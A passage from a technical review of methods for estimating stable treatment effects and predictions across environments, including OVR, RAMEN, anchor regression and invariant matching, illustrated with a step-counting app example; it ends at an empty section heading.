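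Lu and colleagues reweighted every site to the same distribution of 23 covariates, including past earnings, number of children and high school completion. If the CATE given those covariates were the same at every site, the reweighted effects would be equal apart from estimation error. But differences in the covariates explained only about 10% of the variation in effects between sites by one measure. Jin and colleagues cite a figure below 10% from the later journal version. Lu and colleagues deliberately did not assume a stable CATE, since that would have ruled out the variation they wanted to measure. They think features of the sites themselves are a likely explanation for the remaining variation, but unmeasured differences between participants would produce the same pattern.

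Treatment effects can vary enough across sites to matter for decisions. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites* (2024) analysed counselling programmes for French job seekers, which raised employment by about 2 percentage points on average. The standard deviation of the effect across sites was 8 to 9 points, after correction for estimation error. If site effects were normally distributed, the programmes would have lowered employment at about 40% of sites. Differences in take-up did not fully explain the variation. However, these are average effects, so some of the variation could be covariate shift.

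Some evidence points the other way. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared the effects within demographic groups in 27 pairs of original and repeated survey experiments. The effects mostly agreed, mainly because they differed little between groups. This supports effect invariance but makes it less useful, because taking covariates into account doesn't improve a policy if they don't modify the effect.

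Jin and colleagues also discuss a 2016 study by Kern and colleagues, in which covariate adjustment gave estimates that were unbiased on average across sites. The two findings are compatible. If adjustment gives an estimate 10 points too high at one site and 10 points too low at another, its average bias is zero, but it still misleads someone choosing a treatment at either site.

### Which covariates have failed

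These results don't show that effect invariance fails for every covariate set. The replication projects and the welfare experiments adjusted for all the covariates that researchers had recorded, mostly demographic ones, together. Effect invariance has to hold for only one set, which could be a smaller set or one that includes a variable nobody recorded.

The right response depends on why the CATE moved:

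| Why the CATE differs between sites | What might restore stability |
|---|---|
| A hidden effect modifier, such as motivation, has a different distribution | Recording it |
| A recorded covariate is related to a hidden modifier differently at each site | Dropping that covariate |
| The effect depends on a feature of the site, such as the local job market | Comparing many sites with different values of that feature |
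| The treatment itself differs | Describing and recording the version of the treatment |

When adjustment fails, the remedy can be to drop a covariate, as in the model with rest and free time. A study that adjusted for both free time and recent activity would find conditional shift and could wrongly conclude that no stable effect existed. It would be useful for the multi-site analyses to also search over subsets of covariates, as Saengkyongam and colleagues did in HeartSteps.

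The effects of site features are harder to learn than those of personal features. Everyone at a site shares the same local job market, for example, so we get only one value of it from each site. With 59 sites, we might learn how the treatment effect depends on one or two such features, but not on twenty. If we conditioned on the identity of the site, the effect would trivially be the same for everyone at the same site, but we would learn nothing about a new one.

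Subject knowledge can help judge whether conditional effects are likely to be stable across sites. Lal and colleagues expect the effects of a change in video compression to be fairly stable across groups of viewers. The effects of a recommendation algorithm may not be, because recorded covariates don't capture people's tastes well enough.

### Bounding the effect when it moves

If no covariate set seems safe, we can ask how wrong a prediction might be. In *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026) use a randomised trial, covariate records from a new population, and a number Λ ≥ 1 that limits how far the outcomes may shift. For each treatment and covariate value, an outcome must be between 1/Λ and Λ times as likely in the new population as in the trial. With Λ = 1 there is no shift, and with Λ = 2 each outcome can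 be between half and twice as likely.

To find the highest possible mean, we make the largest outcomes Λ times as common and the rest 1/Λ times as common. The probabilities must still sum to 1, which means that the share of outcomes we can raise is 1/(Λ + 1). The highest mean is therefore

Λ/(Λ + 1) · (mean of the top 1/(Λ + 1) of outcomes) + 1/(Λ + 1) · (mean of the rest).

The smallest outcomes give the lowest mean in the same way. The upper bound on the effect is the highest mean with treatment minus the lowest mean without it, and the lower bound is the lowest mean with treatment minus the highest mean without it.

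Suppose that Ben's step counts at home without a prompt are 50, 100, 150, 250, 300 and 350, all equally likely, and that a prompt adds 60 to each. With Λ = 2, the top third of the unprompted counts has a mean of 325 and the rest a mean of 137.5, so the highest possible mean is 262.5. The lowest is 137.5. With a prompt, the range is 197.5 to 322.5. The effect of a prompt on a new user at home could then be anywhere from −65 to +185 steps. The lower bound reaches zero at Λ ≈ 1.38, so a fairly modest shift in the outcomes would cast doubt on whether prompts help. Asiaee and colleagues recommend reporting this tipping point because it doesn't require choosing a value of Λ.

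Their simulations compare the bounds with simpler methods. In a linear example with a hidden effect modifier, the results were:

| Method | Intervals containing the true effect | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for covariates, bootstrap interval | About 70% | 0.80 |
| Bounds with Λ = 1.4 | 97.6% | 1.36 |
| Bounds with Λ = 2 | 100% | 2.76 |
| Worst case, given only the range of outcomes | 100% | 14.6 |

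As the trial grew from 200 to 5,000 participants, the bootstrap interval's coverage fell from about 50% to under 10%, because the interval narrowed around the wrong value. With yes-or-no outcomes, the bounds at Λ = 2 had a mean width of 0.98. A risk difference can only lie between −1 and 1, so bounds this wide rule out only about half of the possible values.

The theorem gives the narrowest bounds that the assumptions allow, but the published algorithm can give wider ones. The algorithm sorts all the outcomes in a treatment group together, so it can shift weight between covariate values, while the theorem allows shifts only within each value. Suppose a prompted user always takes 260 steps at home and 290 at work, and the new user is at home 80% of the time and at work the rest. The mean must be 266, but with Λ = 2 the algorithm gives an upper bound of 272 because it lets the share of time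 at work rise above 20%. Running the algorithm separately for each location would fix this. Asiaee and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real trial, and the bounds don't include sampling error.

The bounds have a bigger drawback for choosing treatments, because they relax full invariance (Λ = 1) rather than the weaker condition that treatment effects are invariant. Cara's step counts are 300 higher than Ben's with and without a prompt, and some of them lie outside Ben's range. No finite Λ would allow for her, although a prompt has the same effect on both of them. The bounds also let outcomes rise without treatment while they fall with it, which is strange to expect if most differences between sites affect treated and untreated groups alike.

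Limiting how much the effect itself can change avoids both problems. Suppose the CATE at the new site differs from the known CATE, τ(x), by at most d at every covariate value. A policy π then gains at least E[π(X)(τ(X) − d)] over never treating, and the rule with the best guarantee treats only where τ(x) is greater than d. With d = 20, the app would still prompt at home, where the known effect is 60 steps. For a user at home 80% of the time, the gain would be at least 32 steps, compared with 48 if the effect did not change. The differences between training sites give a rough idea of d, but only if the new site resembles them. In the French job programmes, a d large enough to cover most sites would far exceed the average effect of 2 points, and without covariates that identify where counselling works, the cautious rule would offer it to no one.

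## Using a stable effect when treatment was not randomised

Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that the treatment in the training data depended only on recorded covariates and chance, as it did in HeartSteps. Hospital records usually don't meet this condition. A doctor may give a drug mainly to patients who look frail without recording that they look frail. Frailty is then a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

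Suppose the walking app's motion sensor detects when a user has just stood up, which is true of half of all moments at home. The app sends a prompt at 80% of those moments and at 20% of the others, but the records omit the sensor reading. The user has then just stood up at 80% of prompted moments and 20% of silent ones. A prompt at home adds 60 steps for both Ben and Cara, but standing up adds more steps for Ben:

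| User | True effect of a prompt | Steps added by standing up | Bias | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 60 | 200 | 0.6 × 200 = 120 | 180 |
| Cara | 60 | 100 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 120 |

With enough data, a test of effect invariance would reject location, even though the effect at home is the same for both users. The opposite mistake, accepting a biased estimate, is worse. If standing up added 200 steps for both users, the measured difference would be 180 for both, so the test would accept an estimate three times the true effect. If prompts then actually removed 20 steps, the measured difference would still be +100, and the app would send prompts that make users walk less.

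Weighting by the probability of treatment doesn't help, because the records give only the overall probability at home. That probability is 50%, so the data look as if the app had assigned treatment at random.

### Using one environment to find the bias in another

Schur, Kühne and colleagues (2026), in *Outstrumental Variable Regression*, use differences in the bias between environments to remove it. Their method, OVR, assumes that if everyone in environment e received treatment t, the mean outcome would be

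βt + αₑ.

This is effect invariance for the empty covariate set, plus the assumption that the effect is linear in the amount of treatment. The level αₑ and the influence of the hidden variables on the outcome can both vary freely. The treatment can also consist of several quantities, each with its own coefficient.

Their simplest example has two environments and one hidden variable U:

Y := βT + λₑU + noise.

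All variables have mean zero, and the noise averages to zero at every value of T. The joint distribution of T and U is the same in both environments, but λ₁ and λ₂ differ. OVR has three steps:

1. **Regression.** Find the mean outcome at each treatment value in each environment. This is μₑ(t) = βt + λₑ·E[U | T = t], where the second term is the bias.
2. **Contrast.** Subtract one regression from the other. The effect βt cancels, which leaves C(t) = (λ₂ − λ₁)·E[U | T = t].
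3. **Adjustment.** Subtract from T its mean among units with the same contrast in the same environment, and do the same for Y. Call the results T̃ and Ỹ.

The contrast doesn't give the size of the bias in either environment, because λ₁ and λ₂ are unknown. But it does give the shape of the bias, since two treatment values with the same contrast must have the same E[U | T] and therefore the same bias. The adjustment removes that bias and leaves

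Ỹ = βT̃ + λₑ(U − E[U | T]) + noise.

The last two terms average to zero at every value of T, so they are uncorrelated with T̃. Multiplying by T̃ and averaging gives β = E[T̃Ỹ] / E[T̃²].

Suppose the app sends zero to three prompts a day. Half of all days are free days, which are marked in the user's calendar. The app has access to the calendar, but the records don't include this information. On free days the app sends two or three prompts 80% of the time and none or one otherwise. On busy days it sends none or one 80% of the time and two or three otherwise. It always chooses between the two numbers by coin flip. On a busy day without prompts, the first user takes 4,000 steps and the second takes 6,000. A free day adds 1,000 steps for the first user and 2,000 for the second, and each prompt adds 100 steps for both users.

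| Prompts that day | Share of free days | Mean steps, first user | Mean steps, second user | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4,200 | 6,400 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 20% | 4,300 | 6,500 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 80% | 5,000 | 7,800 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 80% | 5,100 | 7,900 | 2,800 |

An ordinary regression of steps on prompts gives 340 steps per prompt for the first user and 580 for the second. Days with the same contrast are comparable, and the contrast has one value on days with zero or one prompts and another on days with two or three. Within each of these groups, one more prompt is associated with 100 more steps for both users, which is the correct effect. The analyst can find it without knowing about free days or the coin flip.

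### The two conditions

OVR gives the right answer if two conditions hold:

- **Inclusion restriction.** The contrast determines the bias. If two treatment values have the same contrast, they must have the same bias.
- **Positivity.** The treatment still varies among units with the same contrast.

Every treatment value must also occur in every environment, since otherwise there would be nothing to subtract.

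The two conditions conflict. If the contrast differs at every treatment value, it trivially determines the bias but leaves no variation in treatment to learn from. This rules out a single yes-or-no treatment, such as one prompt or none, because positivity fails if the contrast differs between the two values, and otherwise the inclusion restriction holds only when there is no bias to remove. OVR also fails in the textbook model where T is the sum of U and noise, both normal, because E[U | T] is then proportional to T and the contrast determines T exactly.

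Once we have estimated the contrast, we can use the data to check, at least approximately, whether positivity holds. We can't check the inclusion restriction this way, because it concerns the bias from an unrecorded variable. A bias that is the same in every environment is especially troublesome because it cancels from the contrast along with the effect.

For example, suppose the app sends the larger number of prompts in each pair on 75% of sunny days and 25% of other days, instead of choosing by coin flip. Half of all days are sunny, and sunshine adds 100 steps for both users. Within each pair, days with one more prompt then average 50 more steps because of the weather. The contrasts are unchanged, so OVR would estimate 150 steps per prompt instead of 100.

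Schur and colleagues prove a bound on this error. For a single treatment, it is

|error| ≤ δ / s,

where δ² is the average variance of the bias among units with the same contrast, and s² is the average variance of the treatment left after the adjustment. In the weather example, δ is 25 steps and s is 0.5 prompts, so the bound is 50, which is exactly the error. Had the adjustment left less variation in treatment, the same amount of unexplained bias could have done more damage. But the bound only helps someone who can put a limit on δ from outside knowledge.

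The inclusion restriction is easiest to defend when one environment has no bias, for example because treatment was randomised there. The contrast with that environment is then the bias, apart from a constant. OVR can be used without knowing which environment is unbiased.

### Results on synthetic and real data

Even a small error in the estimated contrast can cause adjustment to remove all the variation in treatment. This happens, for example, if the true contrast is zero everywhere but the estimate is 0.001 × T. Schur and colleagues therefore add random noise to the estimated contrast, roughly as large as its estimation error. In a comparison at a sample size of 10,000, this reduced the typical error in the coefficients by about 21%.

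They tested this smoothed version in six simulated settings with several treatment variables. Three settings met the inclusion restriction, and the other three imposed neither condition. Smoothed OVR had the lowest average error in all six settings at every sample size above 2,000. The good results in the last three settings suggest that a contrast can remove much of the bias without determining all of it. However, the competing methods were weak. Three were versions of linear regression that converge to the same biased answer when the treatment has the same distribution in every environment.

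The real data came from Kuaishou, a short-video platform. In one environment the usual recommender system chose the videos, and in the other they were chosen at random. The six treatment variables were attributes of the video, such as its length and age, and the outcome was the logarithm of watch time. The reference was a linear regression on separate data from the random environment.

| Method | Average distance from the reference coefficients |
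|---|---|
| Smoothed OVR | 0.019 |
| Linear regression plus a neural network | 0.095 |
| Linear regression with a separate level for each environment | 0.104 |
| Linear regression on the pooled data | 0.129 |
| Anchor regression | 0.171 |

OVR's advantage is large, but the test suits it well because half of the training data came from the random environment. Anyone who knew which half that was could have run the reference regression on it directly. Random selection also didn't randomise the attributes separately, so longer videos may differ from shorter ones in ways the data don't record. Schur and colleagues therefore don't interpret the reference coefficients as causal effects of the attributes.

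### Environments that change the treatment

The method's name is a play on instrumental variables, the standard remedy for hidden confounding. An instrument is a variable that changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and is unrelated to the hidden confounder. If the environment is a valid instrument, the effect per unit of treatment is the difference in mean outcome between two environments divided by the difference in mean treatment. For example, if one version of the app sends otherwise similar users one more prompt a day and they walk 100 more steps, each prompt adds 100 steps.

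This fails for the two users in the daily-prompts example. They receive the same number of prompts on average, so the denominator is zero, while their mean step counts differ by 2,500. If the second user happened to receive 0.1 more prompts a day, the formula would give about 25,000 steps per prompt. OVR requires the outcome to respond differently to the hidden variable in different environments, while an instrument works only if that response stays the same, so neither method can replace the other.

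A change in how much the treatment varies can also identify the effect. In a linear model, the covariance of treatment and outcome is β times the variance of the treatment, plus a bias from the hidden confounder. If an environment adds variation to the treatment and changes nothing else, the bias cancels:

β = (change in covariance) / (change in variance).

If the variance rises from 1 to 2 and the covariance from 300 to 400, the effect is 100. *Estimating Causal Effects with Hidden Confounding using Instrumental Variables and Environments* (2022) reviews instrumental variables and the Causal Dantzig, which extends this idea to several treatments. The Causal Dantzig assumes that the bias term is the same everywhere, which is not true in OVR's setting.

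*Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (Kivva, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest earlier result to OVR. It considers a linear model with one treatment, one hidden confounder and a treatment effect that is the same in two environments. If the environments differ only in how strongly the confounder affects the outcome, the data identify the effect, provided the treatment's own noise is not normally distributed. This covers cases where positivity fails for OVR. But if the noise distributions of both the treatment and the confounder change, no method can recover the effect from these data without further assumptions.

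### RAMEN: a stable treatment rule or a stable outcome

Even without hidden confounding, adjusting for the wrong covariates can bias an estimate. Such covariates are called "bad controls", and heart rate after a walk is an example. In a large database, it may be unclear which variables came after the treatment.

*Invariant Representation Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Shi, Veitch and Blei, 2020) uses IRM to remove bad controls. The method trains a model of the outcome that is stable across environments, then compares its predictions with and without treatment. It requires that the records include every direct cause of the outcome, and that the mean outcome given those causes is the same in every environment.

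RAMEN, the method of De Bartolomeis, Kostin and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments*, needs only one of two mechanisms to be stable. Either of these conditions is enough:

- The records include every direct cause of the treatment, and the mean treatment given those causes is the same in every environment.
- The records include every direct cause of the outcome, and the mean outcome given those causes is the same in every environment.

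The algorithm looks for a set of covariates that, when conditioned on, give either the treatment or the outcome a stable mean. It then adjusts for that set using the doubly robust pseudo-outcome. If the app prompts Ben and Cara by the same rule, based only on recorded covariates, the treatment has a stable mean given those covariates. Cara's extra steps then don't bias the estimates, because weighting by the treatment probabilities gives each user's average effect however their step counts differ.

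RAMEN can handle hidden causes of the treatment or of the outcome, but not a hidden direct cause of both. In the motion sensor example, standing up directly affects both prompts and steps, so both conditions fail.

Like ICP, RAMEN requires environments that differ enough to expose unsuitable sets. It also requires that no recorded variable lie on the path from treatment to outcome. If one does and only the outcome is stable, RAMEN tends to adjust for that variable and miss part of the effect.

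In simulations with five environments, RAMEN had a lower error than the IRM-based method whether the treatment, the outcome or both were stable. The gap was clearest when only the treatment was stable. In that case, the IRM-based method did worse than adjusting for all covariates if one of them was a consequence of the outcome. But when the extra covariate was pure noise, adjusting for all covariates sometimes beat RAMEN.

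De Bartolomeis and colleagues also broke both conditions in a simulation based on real covariates from 748 premature infants. RAMEN often selected the empty set, and its error rose to about the level of no adjustment, though it still did better than the IRM-based method. The algorithm always picks the set with the smallest violation, so it returns an estimate even when no set is stable. Reporting no estimate when the smallest violation is clearly above zero would be safer.

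Their real example concerns smoking in pregnancy and birth weight, with 4,642 patients and the quarter of the year in which the baby was born as the environment:

| Method | Estimated effect of smoking on birth weight |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | −275 g |
| Adjustment for all covariates | −158 g |
| IRM-based method | −183 g |
| RAMEN | −215 g |

Earlier studies estimated a reduction of 200 to 250 g, and only RAMEN's estimate falls in that range. This is weak evidence for the method because the estimate varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of about 25 g, and births in spring and autumn may not differ enough to reveal unsuitable covariates.

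### What each method returns

| Method | What must be stable | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variables | The outcome, except for changes caused by the treatment | One effect per unit of treatment |
| OVR | A linear treatment effect | One effect per unit of treatment |
| IRM-based method | The mean outcome given its direct causes, all recorded | The average effect on treated units in each training environment |
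| RAMEN | The mean treatment or the mean outcome given its direct causes, all recorded | The average effect in each training environment |

RAMEN doesn't assume that the effect is stable, so applying its estimates in a new environment requires effect invariance as an extra assumption. OVR already makes that assumption, and its estimate applies to a new user if the assumption holds for that user too. But with a single coefficient, the recommendation is the same for everyone. If each prompt adds 100 steps, the best rule is to send as many prompts as the linear model can be trusted for, both at home and at work. To send prompts only where they help, we would need to estimate how the effect depends on the covariates, which OVR has not yet been shown to do.

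## Relaxing invariance when the goal is to predict outcomes

A stable treatment effect is enough to decide when to prompt Ben or Cara, but not to predict how far either of them will walk. To estimate how many users will reach a daily step goal, we have to predict the outcome itself, and the effect contributes little to that. Suppose the app prompts Ben by coin flip and his half-hour step counts have a standard deviation of 300, which is a variance of 90,000. The prompts account for 0.25 × (0.8 × 60² + 0.2 × 10²) = 725 of that variance, less than 1%. Predicting the rest in a new environment requires either an assumption about how the outcome shifts or data that reveal the shift.

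### Limiting the size of the shift

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, assume that new environments shift the variables in the same directions as the training environments did, up to a chosen size. The anchor A is a variable that records the environment, such as an indicator for each user. For linear predictions Xᵀb, let P_A be the part of the prediction error that A predicts. If A indicates the user, P_A is each user's average error. With all variables centred at zero, anchor regression solves

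minimise E[(Y − Xᵀb − P_A)²] + γ · E[P_A²] over b.

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. Setting γ = 0 removes the differences between environments before fitting the regression, and a very large γ gives the instrumental-variables estimate.

Anchor regression's guarantee applies to linear structural equations in which the environment can add a shift to the covariates, the hidden variables or the outcome, but does not change the coefficients or the noise distribution. The anchor regression objective then equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts in the training directions that are at most √γ times as large as the training shifts, so minimising it gives the linear predictor with the lowest worst-case error over those shifts.

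Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with A = ±1 and a hidden variable H:

X := A + H + noise
Y := X + 2H + noise

H and the noise terms are standard normal. The anchor regression coefficient works out as (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows the mean squared error when a new environment shifts X by a fixed amount in place of A:

| Method | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of √5 | Shift of 5 |
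|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 28.0 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Instrumental variables | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The true causal coefficient is 1, and its error is the same for every shift. But γ = 5 has a lower error until the shift exceeds about 3.5, so the causal coefficient is the better choice only if we expect larger shifts.

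The guarantee is less useful when the environment shifts only the outcome. Ben and Cara are each 150 steps from their shared average, and no choice of b can reduce that gap if their covariates have the same distribution. Anchor regression then gives the same answer as least squares for every γ. With γ = 4, the worst case includes a new user 300 steps from the average, but the prediction for that user is no better than the least-squares prediction.

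### Averaging over environments

We can also model the shift as random and aim for good predictions on average. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, do this for environments that act directly on the outcome. Their main model is

g(Eₑ[Y | X = x]) = βᵀf(x) + αₑ,

where f is a neural network, g is a fixed transformation such as the log-odds, and αₑ is a level for each environment, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Training estimates β, f and the variance of αₑ. For a new environment, the model averages its predictions over the possible values of αₑ.

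If the model is correct, this gives the lowest average loss over environments drawn from the same population as the training ones, but it guarantees nothing for any single environment. If users' levels have a standard deviation of 200 steps, the prediction for a new user will typically be off by that much, before any random variation. With ten half-hour counts from that user, each with a standard deviation of 300 around the prediction, we could reduce the typical error in the level to 86 steps.

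If the outcome is numerical and untransformed, and the treatment is among the inputs, this model implies effect invariance. The model is stricter than effect invariance because it also requires the environment to add the same amount to the outcome at every covariate value. With log-odds, the model keeps the odds ratio constant across environments, but the risk difference can vary.

Slavutsky and Blei tested the model on four tasks that ask whether a molecule is active in a laboratory assay, with groups of molecules that share a core structure as environments. They compared it with ordinary training, IRM and two related methods: CLoVE, which penalises poorly calibrated probabilities, and VaREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments. The accuracies on new groups were:

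| Assay | Ordinary training | IRM | CLoVE | VaREx | Random level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 81.0% | 86.2% | 88.4% | 80.6% | 90.8% |
| 686979 | 79.0% | 72.1% | 73.2% | 72.1% | 82.8% |
| 504332 | 64.9% | 65.3% | 72.8% | 66.3% | 86.6% |
| 686978 | 65.4% | 72.7% | 72.5% | 69.3% | 77.1% |

These gains may be less impressive than they look. On two assays, the new model's accuracy was the same in every run at the precision reported, which could mean it gave almost every molecule the more common label. Its Brier scores (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) fit this explanation. If 13.4% of molecules were active in the third assay, predicting a 13.4% chance for every molecule would score 0.116, slightly better than the model's 0.120. The same calculation comes within 0.02 of the model's score on the other three assays. Comparing the model with a constant prediction would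 settle the question.

The model also did best on coloured digits and on tumour images from new hospitals. In a simulation, its loss was close to the best possible when the environment shifted only the level. When the environment also changed a slope, its loss was further from the optimum but still lower than that of the other methods. Slavutsky and Blei acknowledge that a single added level cannot capture such changes.

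### Inferring the shift from a consequence of the outcome

A consequence of the outcome can reveal how the outcome has changed, even if we never observe the outcome itself. Suppose a new user's watch records heart rate but not steps. Du and Xiang (2022), in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, illustrate the idea with two equations:

Y := aX₁ + X₂ + noise
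X₃ := Y + X₁ + noise

X₁, X₂ and the noise terms are independent and standard normal. Here Y could be steps and X₃ heart rate afterwards. The coefficient a changes between environments, so full invariance fails. The best prediction of Y from all three covariates is

½(a − 1)X₁ + ½X₂ + ½X₃,

which we can't use without knowing a. But we can regress X₃ on X₁ and X₂ in the new environment without any outcomes. This gives

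M = (1 + a)X₁ + X₂.

The best prediction is then ½M − X₁ + ½X₃, with the same coefficients in every environment.

For example, suppose a is 0 in one training environment, 2 in another of equal size, and 5 in the new environment. The regression gives M = 6X₁ + X₂, so the prediction is 2X₁ + ½X₂ + ½X₃, with a mean squared error of 0.5. A least-squares regression on the pooled training data has an error of 2.33 in the new environment if it uses all three covariates, and 17 if it uses only the causes, X₁ and X₂.

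Learning the stable coefficients takes two training environments with different values of a. Within a single environment, M is a fixed combination of X₁ and X₂, so a regression can't separate their contributions.

The same method can recover a change in the outcome's level. If Cara's steps are higher by c, M also rises by c, and the stable relation still gives the right prediction. This works only if the equation for heart rate stays the same. If a new watch read 10 units too high, M and X₃ would both rise by 10, and so would the predicted steps. Invariant matching therefore needs the watches to agree, whereas ICP could exclude heart rate only if they differed.

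*Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) generalises the method to other linear models. At least one covariate must be a direct consequence of the outcome, have an equation that doesn't change, and not be downstream of another consequence whose equation does change. In the example, the weights of ½ are no longer correct if the variance of the outcome's own noise changes. The prediction M − X₁, which uses only the causes, still works, with an error equal to the new noise variance.

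If the algorithm has found a correct relation, its error approaches the relation's prediction error as the training and new samples grow. Finding that relation takes a lot of computation, since an exhaustive search over 15 covariates would examine about 143 million combinations. Du and Xiang also tested the method on COVID cases, training on five western US cities and predicting cases in eight other cities and counties. Its mean squared error averaged 0.31, compared with 0.36 for least squares. The method had a lower error than least squares in five of the eight places, and more than half of the total improvement came from Manhattan.

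The idea also works for yes-or-no outcomes. Goddard, Du and Xiang (2024), in *Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data*, use the fact that the average of a consequence is a mixture of its averages for the two outcomes. Suppose heart rate averages 120 after a walk and 80 otherwise, for every user. If a new user's average at home is 90, the probability of a walk there is

(90 − 80)/(120 − 80) = 25%.

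The outcome's own equation can change in any way, as long as the two averages stay the same given the covariates.

Goddard and colleagues predicted high incomes among college graduates from data on non-graduates, splitting the training data into environments in three different ways. The linear version of their method was 85.0% accurate with two of the splits, compared with about 78% for logistic regression. With the third split, it was 68.4% accurate, compared with 77.0% for logistic regression. It also predicted whether mushrooms growing along paths were edible with 88.1% accuracy, compared with 11.8% for logistic regression. Logistic regression was a very weak baseline here, since reversing all its predictions would have given 88.2% accuracy. ICP found no invariant predictors in either dataset.

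### Re-estimating only the part that changes

If some outcomes from the new environment are available, we can use them to update only the unstable part of the model. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, consider a linear model whose coefficients θₜ change over time and split them into two parts:

θₜ = β + δₜ.

The stable part β is constant over time, and the other part, δₜ, varies. The two parts lie in perpendicular subspaces, which the method estimates from past data. It then estimates β from all the past data and δₜ from a recent window. In one simulation with ten covariates, the stable subspace had seven dimensions, so the method only had to estimate three numbers from each window of 30 observations.

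The stable part must satisfy

Cov(Yₜ − Xₜᵀβ, Xₜᵀβ) = 0 at every time t.

Predicting with β alone then reduces the variance of the error by Var(Xₜᵀβ), so it can never increase it.

For example, suppose steps depend on free time and rest, which have equal variances each week but a changing correlation. Their coefficients are (60, 20) in one week, (20, 60) in the next and (−20, 100) in the third. Both coefficients change, but their sum is always 80, so the stable part is (40, 40). If the covariates are uncorrelated with variance 1 in the third week, using (40, 40) reduces the error variance by 3,200 compared with using neither covariate, while using the first week's coefficients increases it by 2,400.

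The guarantee depends on the same split holding in the future, which past data can't confirm. If it holds and there is plenty of past data, the updated model has a lower expected error than one fitted only to recent outcomes. Estimating a change in the overall level also requires new outcomes, because a constant error doesn't affect the variance.

Effect invariance splits the outcome in a similar way, into a stable effect ψ and a main effect ν that can vary. But it fixes in advance which part is stable, whereas Lazzaretto and colleagues find the stable part from the data. In a linear model with randomised treatment, the stable effect exactly satisfies their covariance condition if we code treatment as T minus its probability, because the treatment terms are then uncorrelated with the covariates. Omitting the varying part does no harm when we compare treatments, but it adds to the error when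 we predict steps.

### Bounding the error of a fixed predictor

When no method can guarantee a good prediction, we may still be able to bound the error. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, combine training data with a causal diagram that marks which equations may change between domains. The bound is the largest expected loss among the structural models that fit the data and the diagram. For discrete variables, their method represents the hidden causes of each variable as a random choice among all possible functions of its observed causes. It requires the probabilities of those choices to match across domains wherever an equation stays the same, and then maximises the loss. They also give an algorithm that searches for the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss.

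One of their examples has ten binary causes. The outcome Y is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, but a hidden variable reverses it 20% of the time. W records whether a reversal occurred, almost perfectly in training but at random in the new environment. Z copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. Their equations imply these error rates:

| Predictor uses | Training 1 | Training 2 | New environment |
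|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |

The paper prints slightly different figures, such as 4% instead of 2%. Z is the best of the three in the new environment because its equation doesn't change, even though Z isn't a cause of Y. Restricting the model to causes would quadruple the error.

The bounds can be very wide when hidden confounding is possible. In another example, X and Y are binary and share a hidden cause. A classifier that predicts the opposite of X is wrong about 10% of the time in one training environment and 5% in the other. The new environment takes its equation for Y from the first and its equation for X from the second. Solving the paper's equations for the worst case, a calculation the paper doesn't include, gives an error of 96% in the new environment. The error can be this high because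 the training data are compatible with X having almost no effect on Y, in which case the hidden cause could produce the opposite association in the new environment.

### Why stable predictors are hard to find

Several of these methods, like ICP, search through sets of variables, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of variables. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that no algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general. They consider a linear model with two environments and assume that all the covariances are known exactly. The problem is to decide whether some set of covariates has least-squares coefficients that are the same in both environments and not all zero.

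Checking whether one set is stable takes only two regressions, but Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stable set exists is NP-hard. They show how to convert any instance of 3SAT, a standard problem about whether a logical formula can be true, into two covariance matrices that have a stable set exactly when the formula can be true. A fast algorithm for finding stable sets would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, along with every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

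More data would not help, because the covariances are already exact. The problem is hard even when the data uniquely identify the correct set. In sparse regression, fast methods such as the Lasso can predict well even if they select the wrong variables, but here no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and searching the 16 subsets of four covariates in HeartSteps takes little time.

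The result also extends to effect invariance, by an argument that is not in the paper. If the covariates are normally distributed with mean zero, and the treatment effect has the same covariances that the outcome had in the original problem, then a set with stable, non-zero coefficients is an effect-invariant set that helps predict the effect. Deciding whether such a set exists is therefore just as hard.

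Gu and colleagues offer a faster estimator that doesn't require exact stability:

minimise (average squared error across environments) + γ · Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ| over β.

The weight wⱼ is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when the model includes covariate j, so unstable covariates incur a larger penalty. A separate setting limits the computation used to calculate the weights. The estimator is pooled least squares when γ = 0 and recovers the causal coefficients when γ is large enough, but a low computation limit is sufficient for this recovery only if the variables are related in a suitably simple way.

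Intermediate values of γ keep some of the information in unstable covariates. In Gu and colleagues' version of the cow and camel example, the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in the other. An invariant model ignores the background, although using it would help in any new environment where the background matched the animal more than half the time. For each γ, the estimator has the best worst-case performance over a set of possible environments that allows more variation in the unstable directions.

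### Methods by goal

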